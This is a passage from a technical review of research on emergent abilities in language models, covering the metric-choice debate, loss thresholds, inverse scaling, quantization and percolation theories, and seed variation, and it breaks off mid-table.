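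Each point also usually comes from a single training run. The random seed can affect results, as it did with the Pythia models, so an unlucky run at one size could make the next size look like a breakthrough.

The thresholds in the table also depend on how a model was trained and tested. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-bench tasks on which the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA scored close to chance, while a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters and less training compute scored above it. They suggest that better training data may be part of the reason. Researchers also found that training models to write out the intermediate steps of a sum helped with eight-digit addition in models with as few as 40 million parameters. A statement such as "arithmetic emerges at 10^22 operations" therefore applies to one family of models, trained on one body of text and tested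 in one way.

### How all-or-nothing scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from researchers' choice of metric. Their argument starts from the smooth fall in loss as models grow. The probability p that a model gives to the right token is e^(−loss), so p rises smoothly as the loss falls.

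Now suppose that a correct answer is L tokens long, and that the metric is exact string match, which gives credit only if every token is right. If a mistake on one token makes a mistake on the others no more or less likely, the chance of a fully correct answer is p multiplied by itself L times:

Accuracy ≈ p^L

Another metric could be the number of incorrect tokens, which averages L × (1 − p) and so falls linearly as p rises. The table compares the two metrics for a five-token answer.

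| Chance that each token is right (p) | Loss per token | Fully correct answers (p^5) | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 95% | 0.05 |

Raising p from 0.3 to 0.5 removes one wrong token per answer but raises exact match by only three percentage points. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 removes two wrong tokens and raises exact match by 56 points. Someone who saw only the column of fully correct answers would think the model had suddenly learned the task between the second and third rows. The effect is stronger for longer answers. With 20 tokens, exact match is only 12% when p is 0.9, but 82% when p is 0.99.

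Small tests make the curve look more abrupt than it is. At p = 0.3, a model gets about one answer in 410 fully right. On a test of 100 questions, it has a 78% chance of scoring zero, which would lead a reader to conclude that it can't do the task. On a test of 10,000 questions, it would get about 24 answers fully right, showing that it already had a weak form of the ability.

The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. If a model's errors cluster in the same answers, more answers will be entirely right than p^L implies. In the extreme case, where each answer is either all right or all wrong, accuracy is p and the effect disappears. The formula therefore gives only the rough shape of the curve, since actual accuracy depends on how errors cluster.

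Multiple-choice questions need a separate argument, because the answer is often a single letter. They are usually scored 1 if the model gives its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. With two options, the score stays at 0 as the probability of the correct one rises from 45% to 49%, then becomes 1 at 51%. *From Approximation to Emergence* generalizes this with a formula in which the reported score is the probability that some continuous quantity Z exceeds a threshold τ. A threshold produces a jump in the benchmark average only when many questions cross it at about the same model size. If they cross at different sizes, the average rises gradually even though each question's score flips at once.

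### Three tests of the objection

The Stanford group first tested the idea on four models from the GPT-3 family, available through OpenAI's paid service. They asked the models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact match, scores on the longer answers jumped as model size increased. When the group scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer, performance improved gradually. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model was right more often than chance. Accuracy also fell as answers got longer, at roughly the rate the formula implies.

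Berti and colleagues object that edit distance measures how an answer looks rather than how good it is. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, so an answer of 2724 is only one edit away from correct but is off by 7,000. They also object to the logarithmic vertical axis on the graph of the retest. The step from 1% to 10% takes up as much room on that axis as the step from 10% to 100%, so a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks like part of a steady trend.

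The complaint about the axis is fair as an objection to whether the model suddenly became useful. It has less force against the claim that the change was predictable, because forecasters can use low but measurable success rates in small models. A bigger weakness is the spacing of the four models, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is about 26 times the size of the next largest, so neither these data nor the original graphs can show whether progress between those two sizes was smooth or sudden.

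The second test covered BIG-bench as a whole. The group argued that if abilities really jump, they should do so under any reasonable metric. They used BIG-bench's own score for jumps, which divides the total rise in performance by the typical step between neighbouring model sizes (the square root of the median squared step). Of 39 metrics, at most five showed signs of a jump on any task. Berti and colleagues report that the cutoff was a score of 100 and think this far too strict. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have a total rise of 85 points and a typical step of 10, which gives only 8.5. The score is also flawed because 11 models that improve by the same amount at each step get a 10, which is higher than the score for those four models.

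Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the emergent abilities that Wei had annotated by hand, and found that over 92% of them appeared under two metrics, exact string match and the multiple-choice grade. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common those metrics are. If most BIG-bench tasks used one of the two as their main score, most jumps would appear under them whatever their cause. Rescoring the same answers gave stronger evidence. When the group took tasks on which LaMDA had jumped under the multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, a continuous metric based on the probabilities the model gives to each option, the jumps disappeared.

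For the third test, they deliberately produced jumps in networks that process images, where nobody had reported any. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed small photographs, and their average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the count rose sharply at a particular network size. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they were credited only for labelling several characters in a row correctly.

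These experiments show that the choice of metric alone can create a jump, but not that it created every jump in language models, and the group did not claim that it had. The paper states that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that only some of the reported ones appear to be mirages. It also warns that a few results could look like breakthroughs through luck alone, because at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families give nearly 90,000 combinations to inspect.

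### Jumps and thresholds under other metrics

Wei and colleagues had examined the metrics a year before this criticism. For six BIG-bench tasks with sudden jumps, they calculated LaMDA's loss on the correct answers. The loss fell steadily even among small models whose accuracy was no better than guessing, which supports the idea that accuracy hides early progress. But they found nothing in the loss that indicated when accuracy would start to rise. On three of the tasks, the loss began to fall faster at that same point. If p can start rising faster without warning, a smooth formula linking p to accuracy is not much help in predicting when accuracy will jump.

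They also rescored three tasks with metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU, which compares short runs of words in the model's output with those in a reference answer, and the jumps remained. The Stanford group replied that BLEU is itself a sharp metric, even though it gives partial credit. It takes a geometric mean of the match rates for runs of one, two, three and four words, so a zero for any length makes the whole score zero. A three-word answer that matches the reference perfectly scores zero because it contains no run of four words.

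The most direct challenge came from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which proposed plotting scores against training loss instead of model size. One reason was that the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA had beaten the largest GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more and better-filtered text. The researchers trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese, tested saved checkpoints of each on 12 benchmarks, and added 28 smaller training runs. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

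On eight of the benchmarks, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, every model stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Du and colleagues also scored the exam questions with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, and still found the threshold.

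Du and colleagues argue that the improvement in Brier score before the threshold was not real progress. On a test with four options per question, each correct equally often, a model that always gives 100% to option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that always gives 25% to each option has 0.75. Lower is better, so the second model looks twice as good, although neither has learned anything about the questions. Any score above 0.75 is worse than the score from giving every option equal probability. Du and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the Stanford group's rescoring of LaMDA. On their reading of how the scores were calculated, only the largest model beat the guessing baseline on those tasks, so the smooth curves mostly showed models becoming better calibrated while still guessing.

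This finding is a good reply to the claim that continuous metrics remove emergence, but it supports a different kind of emergence from the one in the original graphs. Performance stays at the baseline until the loss reaches a threshold, then improves gradually as the loss falls further. Extrapolating from the flat part of the curve would miss this improvement, but the finding is not evidence that an ability arrives all at once.

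It also makes prediction easier in one respect. Once somebody has found the threshold η for a task, a scaling law can turn it into a model size. If the amount of training text is fixed and the loss is a floor plus (N₀/N)^α, where N is the number of parameters, the ability should appear when

N ≥ N₀ × (η − floor)^(−1/α)

However, researchers can locate the threshold only by training at least one model past it. The value of 2.2 is also specific to one mixture of text and one way of dividing it into tokens, and Du and colleagues warn against comparing losses between models trained on different text.

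Loss can also be a poor guide to a model's abilities when the training text changes midway. Berti and colleagues describe experiments in which Elhady and others (2025) gave a 7-billion-parameter model further training, one version on Basque alone and another on Basque with some English. The two became equally good at predicting Basque text, but the version with English gained eight percentage points on multiple-choice tests between 2,000 and 4,000 training steps, while the Basque-only version showed no such gain. The Basque-only version had quickly lost the ability to learn from examples in its prompt, which its loss on Basque text did not reflect.

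Later evidence is mixed on whether jumps are common. A study by Sun and Wang (2025), summarized by Berti and colleagues, examined more than 5,000 entries on public leaderboards and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. The curves were gradual and sometimes wavy. This is useful evidence about the whole population of models, but pooling can hide jumps. If each model family jumped at a different size, the average would still rise slowly. In a more controlled experiment, Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Models below a certain size learned almost none of the invented facts, while larger ones learned many. The transition also appeared in the loss, a continuous metric.

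*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a small model's output, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. It leaves open which changes in behaviour reflect a change of mechanism inside the model.

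Whether a jump appears can also depend on the prompt. Most of the early tests included a few worked examples in the prompt. Lu and others (2023) removed the examples and ran 22 tasks on four families of models. Berti and colleagues report that the jumps disappeared on all but two tasks, one that relied on memory and one on grammar. Krakauer and colleagues note the interpretation that many "emergent abilities" were one ability, learning from examples in the prompt, which improves predictably with size. If so, there would be far fewer surprises to predict. Newer models solve many hard tasks without examples, so the result applies best to models of that period.

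### Whether a smooth curve amounts to a prediction

If every jump vanished under a suitable metric, that would show that the abilities did not appear suddenly, but not that anyone could have predicted them. The computer scientist Tianshi Li made this point to Quanta Magazine (2024), noting that the Stanford paper doesn't explain how to tell which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. The Stanford group did make predictions and confirm them, but these were about the effects of rescoring existing models.

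Their formula suggests a way to forecast scores. Suppose that three small models, each ten times the size of the last, have losses of 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4 per token on the answers to a five-token task. Since p^5 = e^(−5 × loss), their exact-match scores should be about 0.03%, 2% and 14%. It would be hard to extrapolate from the scores alone, but the loss halves with each tenfold increase in size. If that continues, the next model will have a loss of 0.2 and get about 37% of the answers right. A forecaster could record this prediction before training the model and then test it.

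The prediction could fail in several ways. The loss curve might bend, as it did in the LaMDA tests. Small errors in the predicted loss also become larger errors in the score, so if the true loss were 0.1, the score would be 61% instead of 37%. And someone must choose the task and write the correct answers in advance, which is impossible for an ability nobody has thought of. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei argues that emergence matters partly because researchers have not tested every possible task.

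Performance on multiple-choice tests is even harder to predict. Schaeffer and Koyejo returned to the problem with a larger team in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). The paper followed individual questions through each step of the scoring, using five model families and 12 benchmarks. The first step takes the probability of the correct answer among everything the model might write next. The second compares it with the probabilities of the other listed options, and the last records whether the correct option had the highest probability.

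On a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer rose reliably with compute, with a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. That share fell to about 40% when the probability was compared with those of the other options, and converting the result to a right-or-wrong mark weakened the relationship further. This happens because the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. If a model gives 40% to the correct option out of four, it is marked right when the rest is split evenly among the wrong options, but wrong when one of them gets 50%. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probability of every wrong option will change, and those probabilities can vary by several orders of magnitude for the same probability of the right answer.

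Averaging over many questions doesn't cancel out the fluctuations, and the Brier score doesn't solve the problem, because it also depends on the probabilities given to the wrong options. This qualifies the group's earlier conclusion that continuous metrics make performance smooth and predictable, since a metric can be free of jumps and still be only loosely related to compute.

### When only complete success counts

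According to Niroula's note on the debate, Wei answered the critics by saying that exactness matters in arithmetic. People need a calculator to get every digit right. Similarly, a program with one wrong character may not run, and a bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account. For such tasks, an all-or-nothing metric measures what the user needs, so a sudden rise in it is a sudden rise in usefulness even if the underlying probabilities changed slowly.

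The same arithmetic applies to tasks with many steps. If a model has to get 100 steps right and cannot recover from a mistake, a success rate of 99% per step gives it a 37% chance of finishing, and a rate of 99.9% gives it a 90% chance. For the person who assigned the task, an improvement of less than one percentage point per step has turned a model that usually failed into one that usually succeeds. But partial credit better reflects the value of a translation or a first draft that somebody will correct, so the gradual curve is the better description for those tasks.

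Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want, and say they know of no study on whether human judgments of quality have thresholds. A continuous metric is more likely to reveal a trend in small models, but working out what that trend will mean in practice often requires an all-or-nothing metric.

### Scores that fall before they rise

Larger models do worse on some tasks, although both sides of the argument over metrics usually assume that performance improves with scale, whether slowly or suddenly. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest to find such tasks, described in *Inverse Scaling*. From 99 entries they chose 11 that showed the effect across several families of models. In one, the prompt redefined π as 462 and asked a question that depended on the new value, and larger models were more likely to use the usual value. Another added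 the word "not" to ordinary quiz questions, and larger models tended to answer as if it weren't there. The organizers traced the failures to causes such as a strong tendency to repeat memorized text, or doing an easier task that resembles the real one.

The contest scored these entries with continuous, loss-based metrics, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the declines. A forecaster could have extrapolated the smooth declines and predicted that larger models would do even worse. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, then tested PaLM on the 11 tasks. The largest PaLM model was trained with about five times the compute of any model in the contest. Performance still fell with size on only four tasks, while on six it fell and then rose, and on one it rose throughout.

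They propose that small models can do neither the real task nor the easier one that resembles it, that medium-sized models give wrong answers because they learn the easier task, and that large models learn to ignore it. Wei, Kim and colleagues did not test this directly, but a single worked example in the prompt, which makes the real task clearer, stopped the decline on the remaining four. The recovery was often incomplete, and on several tasks the largest model was still no better than the smallest. McKenzie and colleagues found the opposite pattern on a task that tested whether models would obey an instruction planted in their input, where performance first improved with scale and then got worse.

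Reversals of this kind may explain some of the flat curves that look like the absence of an ability. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted the questions in a benchmark by difficulty. As models grew, scores on hard questions fell and later rose, while scores on easy questions rose, fell, and then rose steadily. For a while the two trends cancelled out, so the average stayed flat. It rose sharply once scores on the easy questions began to improve again.

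Wu and Lo forecast the jump by fitting one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, then combining them. Berti and colleagues report that this worked better than the usual S-shaped curve on MMLU, arithmetic and a set of Persian questions. They caution that sorting questions by difficulty requires results from existing models, and that Wu and Lo concentrated on multiple-choice questions. Even so, the small models' results contained information about the coming rise that was lost when scores were averaged across all the questions.

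## Mathematical models of sudden skills under smoothly falling loss

Wu and Lo extended two curves without explaining their shapes. Other researchers have started from simple assumptions about what a network learns and derived both a smooth fall in loss and the sudden appearance of particular skills. Researchers could use such a theory to predict a skill that small models show no trace of, provided its assumptions hold for real text.

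### Many small steps under a smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that knowledge comes in indivisible units called quanta. A quantum might be a single fact or a procedure such as continuing a numbered list, and a network has either learned it or not. Networks learn the most frequently used quanta first. The frequency of use follows a power law, so the kth most common quantum helps predict a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is positive.

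Suppose each token depends on one quantum, and the loss on the token is 1 if the network hasn't learned that quantum and 0 if it has. The average loss is then the share of tokens whose quantum the network hasn't learned. After the network has learned the first n quanta, this share is proportional to the sum of 1/k^(α+1) over every k above n, which is close to 1/(α × n^α). The loss therefore falls as a power of the number of quanta learned.

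The table shows the ten most common quanta when α is 1, assuming that a network needs the same number of examples to learn each quantum. A quantum that is a quarter as common as another therefore takes four times as much training text to learn.

| Quantum | Share of tokens that need it | Training text needed (first quantum = 1) | Loss remaining afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8% | 1 | 0.392 |
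| 2 | 15.2% | 4 | 0.240 |
| 3 | 6.8% | 9 | 0.173 |
| 4 | 3.8% | 16 | 0.135 |
| 5 | 2.4% | 25 | 0.110 |
| 6 | 1.7% | 36 | 0.093 |
| 7 | 1.2% | 49 | 0.081 |
| 8 | 0.9% | 64 | 0.071 |
| 9 | 0.8% | 81 | 0.064 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 100 | 0.058 |

A model tested only on the seventh quantum would score zero until its training text reached 49 units, and full marks after that. Learning that quantum lowers the average loss by only 0.012. Going from two learned quanta to four multiplies the remaining loss by 0.56, and going from four to eight multiplies it by 0.53. As the number of quanta grows, the ratio for each doubling approaches 0.5, as in a power law.

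Real language models have much flatter loss curves. Across six Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues measured an α of 0.083 for loss against number of parameters. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, doubling a model's size doubles its number of quanta but reduces its loss by only about 6%.

### Tests of the quantization model

The group first built a task that satisfied the assumptions. Each input was a string of zeros and ones that included a marker for one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to report whether three particular positions out of 100 held an odd or even number of ones. Subtask frequencies followed a power law. Small networks learned the subtasks abruptly and roughly in order of frequency, while their average loss followed a power law. The mechanism can therefore work, but here the researchers had built the separate skills and their frequencies into the data.

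For natural language, Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million individual tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, as expected if the token depends on a single quantum. More often it fell at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on many quanta, but this explanation could fit almost any smooth curve. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work by Kangaslahti and others that gives some independent support for hidden steps. They split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that were not visible in the average.

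Michaud and colleagues also searched for the quanta themselves. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those for which training would adjust the parameters in similar ways. One group consisted of numbers that continued a sequence. If the theory is right, group size should fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The result agrees with the theory, but the test is not demanding, because the corrected Hoffmann formula, which allows for a floor under the loss, has an exponent of 0.3478 for parameters and would imply −1.35, also within the margin of error.

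The theory is easier to test when it links two exponents that researchers can measure separately. If loss above the floor falls as 1/N^α with the number of parameters N, it should fall as 1/D^(α/(α+1)) with the amount of data D, which is always slower. An exponent of 0.3478 for parameters then implies about 0.26 for data, but the fitted value is 0.3658. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports the same kind of error, finding that the quantization model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training steps. One of the paper's alternatives, the Domino model, uses a different rule for how long each skill takes to learn and makes the two exponents equal, which is closer to published results. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the quantization model to cases where both model size and unique training text limit the number of quanta. The extended formula interpolates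 between the two limits because the theory does not determine how they combine.

A smooth loss curve is not itself evidence for quanta, because a model without quanta can also predict one. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the data exponent from two measurable properties of text: how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. The formula has no adjustable parameters, and it matched the results of training runs on two datasets. It predicts the loss curve from the text alone, whereas the quantization model requires measuring α first. But the formula does not include skills, so it cannot predict when one will appear.

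### Tasks that need several concepts at once

The quantization model assumes that each skill arrives abruptly. According to *Position*, a 2025 paper on simplified linear networks, Nam and colleagues (2024) instead derived this abruptness from the training process. In their model, progress on each skill follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first and then fast. A third possibility is that simple skills improve gradually and only their combination appears suddenly.

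In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied this with a diffusion model, a network that produces images by gradually removing noise. They trained it on images of circles or triangles that were red or blue and large or small, using four of the eight combinations, and then asked it for the other four. Three of these differed from a training combination in only one respect, while the fourth, a small blue triangle, differed from every training combination in at least two. The network could produce the first three after about 20 passes through the data. The ability to produce the small blue triangle appeared quite suddenly after about 40.

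Color was the bottleneck, since the network got shape and size right much earlier. Progress looked smooth when the researchers added the scores for the three concepts, but sudden when they multiplied them. Exact-match scoring of long answers involves the same multiplication, over tokens instead of concepts. Multiplying also suits this task, because an image with even one concept wrong isn't what the user asked for.

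Okawa and colleagues describe the effect with a simple formula. Suppose that at every step a network has a probability p of learning each of n concepts, independently of the others, and that it never forgets one. The chance that it knows all of them after t steps is

(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

If p is 10%, the chance of knowing a single concept is 65% after 10 steps. For a task that needs ten concepts, the chance is 1% after 10 steps, 27% after 20 and 86% after 40. The delay grows slowly with the number of concepts. Reaching a 50% chance of success takes 7 steps for one concept, 26 for ten and 48 for a hundred. A network that has mastered a few combinations may therefore soon master many more.

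The formula assumes that a network that has learned the separate concepts can combine them, which is sometimes false. When the researchers chose a different set of four training combinations, the network drew small triangles when it should have drawn small circles, and further training on the missing combinations did not fix this. The predicted order of learning also held only partly for photographs of faces. The network produced one combination missing from its training data before it had mastered the ones it was trained on. The researchers attribute this to the larger number of women in the photographs.

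### Combinations of skills in ordinary text

To use that formula, a forecaster has to know which concepts a task needs. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) avoid this by assuming that understanding any short passage takes a fixed number of skills, drawn at random from a long list that nobody has to write down. A model counts as understanding a passage if it can answer multiple-choice questions about it, such as whom a pronoun refers to. They also assume that the scaling law holds and that the share of mistakes closely follows the loss above the floor.

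Their main argument has four steps:

1. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of passages. Because each passage uses a random mixture of skills, a theorem about random graphs limits how far the mistakes can pile up on particular skills. Most skills must therefore have an error rate not far above 10%.
2. A larger model with half the loss above the floor makes mistakes on 5% of passages.
3. If someone joins the passages in pairs, the larger model makes a mistake in at most 10% of the joined passages.
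4. A joined passage needs twice as many skills, which one can treat as a random set of pairs. The theorem then gives the larger model the same guarantee for pairs of skills that the smaller one had for single skills.

Arora and Goyal assume that multiplying both parameters and data by ten roughly halves the loss above the floor, which is close to the drop to 44% in the corrected formula. Under their assumption, each tenfold increase doubles the number of skills a model can combine at a given level of competence. Most of these combinations must be new to the model, because there are more than 10^27 ways to choose eight skills from a list of 10,000, while a large training set has around 10^13 tokens.

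This theory predicts gradual improvement, which Arora and Goyal call "slow emergence". It is of little use for predicting a particular skill, because its guarantee covers most skills without identifying the exceptions. It also cannot give separate rates of progress for areas such as mathematics and coding, because that would require knowing how the loss falls in each.

Yu, Kaur and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, turned the idea into a test for chatbots in *Skill-Mix* (2023). They listed 101 skills, such as using a metaphor or a red herring, and 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing or dueling. In each task, the chatbot must use several randomly chosen skills in a few sentences about a randomly chosen topic. The table shows the share of tasks on which GPT-4 gave each chatbot full marks for at least one of three attempts.

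| Chatbot | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | 5% | 0% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 22% | 5% | 2% | not tested | not tested |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion | 28% | 2% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |

The larger LLaMA-2 models were better at combining two skills, as the theory predicts, but the 13-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 70-billion one on three and four. The theory also suggests that a model ten times larger should handle four skills at least as well as the smaller one handles two. The largest LLaMA-2 earned full marks less often on four skills than the smallest did on two (0% against 5%), but it showed a larger share of the requested skills on average (44% against 37%). Neither result is conclusive, because the models shared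 a training set, so only their parameters grew tenfold, and because the theory concerns understanding passages, not writing them. The scores also depend heavily on the grader. When LLaMA-2 70B graded its own answers, it gave them full marks on 90% of the two-skill tasks.

Yu and colleagues had better evidence that GPT-4 could combine skills in new ways. They removed the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill if the answer mentioned it by name. They then estimated that at most 7% of the possible five-skill tasks, and 0.1% of the six-skill tasks, had a matching passage in a large public collection of web text. GPT-4 got full marks on 12% of the five-skill tasks and 8% of the six-skill tasks, more than it could have by copying alone. The estimate assumes that skills occur independently of one another, which the researchers checked only for pairs, and that the public collection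 resembles GPT-4's undisclosed training text.

### Links between concepts and a predicted threshold

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) uses an invented language to study how a network learns which combinations of entities and properties make sense. The language has 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally into ten classes. In English, for example, a man or a lawyer can be tall and can walk, while a telephone can ring. A network that has read about walking men, tall men and tall lawyers has enough information to infer that lawyers can walk, even if it has never read about a walking lawyer.

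Imagine a diagram with a dot for every entity and every property, and a line between two dots whenever a sentence has paired them. The inference about lawyers is possible because a path of lines connects "lawyer" to "walk". Percolation theory, which physicists use to study how separate clusters join up, predicts when most of the dots become connected. Let E be the number of entities, K the number of properties and p the probability that a given line exists. An entity has lines to p × K properties on average, and each of those has lines to about p × E other entities. Following two lines therefore multiplies the number of entities reached by p² × E × K. If this is below 1, the chain dies out, and if it is above 1, the chain spreads through much of the diagram. The threshold is

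p = 1/√(E × K), or about √(E × K) lines in total

For a single class of 90 entities and 1,800 properties, that is about 400 lines out of a possible 162,000, so a network could begin to generalize after seeing a tiny share of the valid pairs. Since it sees new pairs as training goes on, the number of training steps before it generalizes should be proportional to the square root of the number of properties, so four times as many properties should take twice as many steps.

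Lubana and colleagues tested this on a small transformer, the type of network behind GPT models. It learned the grammar within about 100 steps, and at around 1,000 steps it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together. Its ability to match entities with descriptive properties stayed at about 15% until roughly 10,000 steps, then climbed to 30–35%. Memorizing the pairs it had seen could have raised this to at most 20%. When the researchers changed the number of properties, the step at which the climb began scaled with the square root of that number, as predicted.

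The prediction failed for a related task, unscrambling sentences. There the wait grew as K^1.5, so quadrupling the number of properties made it eight times as long. When the researchers doubled the number of entities, this exponent rose to nearly 2, while the one for matching properties stayed at 0.5. They can't explain this but suspect the task also depends on other things the network must learn.

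The successful result is unusual because it is a numerical prediction of when an ability will appear, derived from a mechanism. However, it gives only how the threshold changes with the language. Finding the number of training steps for any one language still takes an experiment. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) applies similar mathematics to skills instead of words and finds smoother curves for tasks that mix skills at different levels.

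### The order in which real models learn

Several of these theories imply that models should learn skills in a stable order, with simple or common ones first. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, using checkpoints from four families of language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form, and 38 that chained simple operations, such as forming the "-ing" verb and then putting it in capitals. They recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task.

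Models learned the tasks in a similar order even when they were trained on different data. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. They learned copying early and translation later. In 54 of 76 cases, they learned a chained task no earlier than its parts, leaving 22 exceptions. The agreement between models fell substantially when the researchers used each model's own best score to define when it had learned a task.

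This is good evidence that a forecaster could use the order in which one model learns skills to predict the order in another. It doesn't show that frequency of use sets the order, since Liu and colleagues didn't measure frequencies. They also predicted the learning curves of chained tasks from those of other tasks that the model processed in a similar way internally, explaining 68% to 84% of the variation on average. But they measured that similarity using only prompts the model had answered correctly, so the method needs a model that can already do the task.

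### Why a forecast needs skills that someone can count

Michaud and colleagues point out that their theory would let researchers forecast future capabilities if they could estimate how often a skill helps to predict the training text. For example, suppose models learn a skill that helps with one token in a million after training on 10 billion tokens. A skill that helps with one token in 20 million should then take 200 billion tokens to learn, if the model is large enough.

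Nobody has a list of the skills or their frequencies. Three-digit addition could count as one skill or as thousands of memorized answers, and each choice gives different frequencies. The grouping method doesn't settle this, because the researchers had to choose the number of groups, and Liu and colleagues note that the groups often don't correspond to skills a person would recognize. Counting plus signs wouldn't give the frequency of addition, since adding also helps to predict the total on a receipt or the final score of a match. If the estimated frequency is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the predicted amount of training text. Skills may also depend on one another, in which case their frequencies alone would not determine the order in which a model learns them.

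Facts are easier to list and count. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, used this to explain why their models suddenly memorized invented biographies at a certain size. They treat a network as having limited capacity, which training allocates wherever it lowers the loss most. As a network grows, each additional unit of capacity used for ordinary web text brings a smaller benefit, because the loss on that text follows a power law. Because every biography is equally common, each unit used for biographies brings the same benefit, which is proportional to their share of the training text. A small network therefore uses all its capacity for web text. Above a certain size, biographies become the better use of capacity, and the network learns most of them at once. In the quantization model's terms, many quanta with the same frequency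 are learned together, so the jump also appeared in the loss.

The experiments fit this account. Models with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of 320,000 biographies when these made up 25% or less of the training text, and began to improve steadily once the share passed 30%. At 20%, recall did not improve even after about 3,000 exposures to each biography. The theory also predicts that the required share falls as a power law with model size, and Gu and colleagues confirmed this for the invented biographies and for real facts from Wikipedia. A developer could therefore measure the critical share in several small models and extrapolate it to a large one. Testing a small model only on the mixture planned for the large one might not reveal that the large model will acquire the skill, because the small model could score close to zero.

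## Training experiments that track when and how an ability forms

In the quantization model and similar theories, the point at which a skill appears depends only on the training text and the size of the network. Researchers can't test this assumption with most scaling curves, because the curves come from a single training run at each size. With small models, they can repeat a run hundreds of times and compare checkpoints saved before and after an ability appears. These experiments show how much of a jump in ability comes from chance and what changes inside the model when it happens.

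### Hundreds of runs that differ only in their random seed

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on addition problems with up to 35 digits and tested them on longer problems with 40 digits. The researchers varied the network's width and depth and trained each size with 200 different seeds.

At many sizes, the scores fell into two clusters, runs that had mostly failed and runs that had mostly succeeded. A graph with one run per size could therefore show smooth or sudden improvement, depending on which runs it included. On a similar task that involved counting, the researchers drew one curve for each of 250 seeds. Seed 93 produced the sharpest jump and seed 205 the steadiest rise, though both used the same data and settings.

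For example, suppose a successful run scores 90% on a test and a failed run scores 5%, and the chance of success rises steadily from 20% to 80% over four model sizes.

| Model size | Chance of success | Average score over many runs | Most common score | One possible set of single runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 20% | 22% | 5% | 5% |
| Small | 40% | 39% | 5% | 5% |
| Medium | 60% | 56% | 90% | 5% |
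| Large | 80% | 73% | 90% | 90% |

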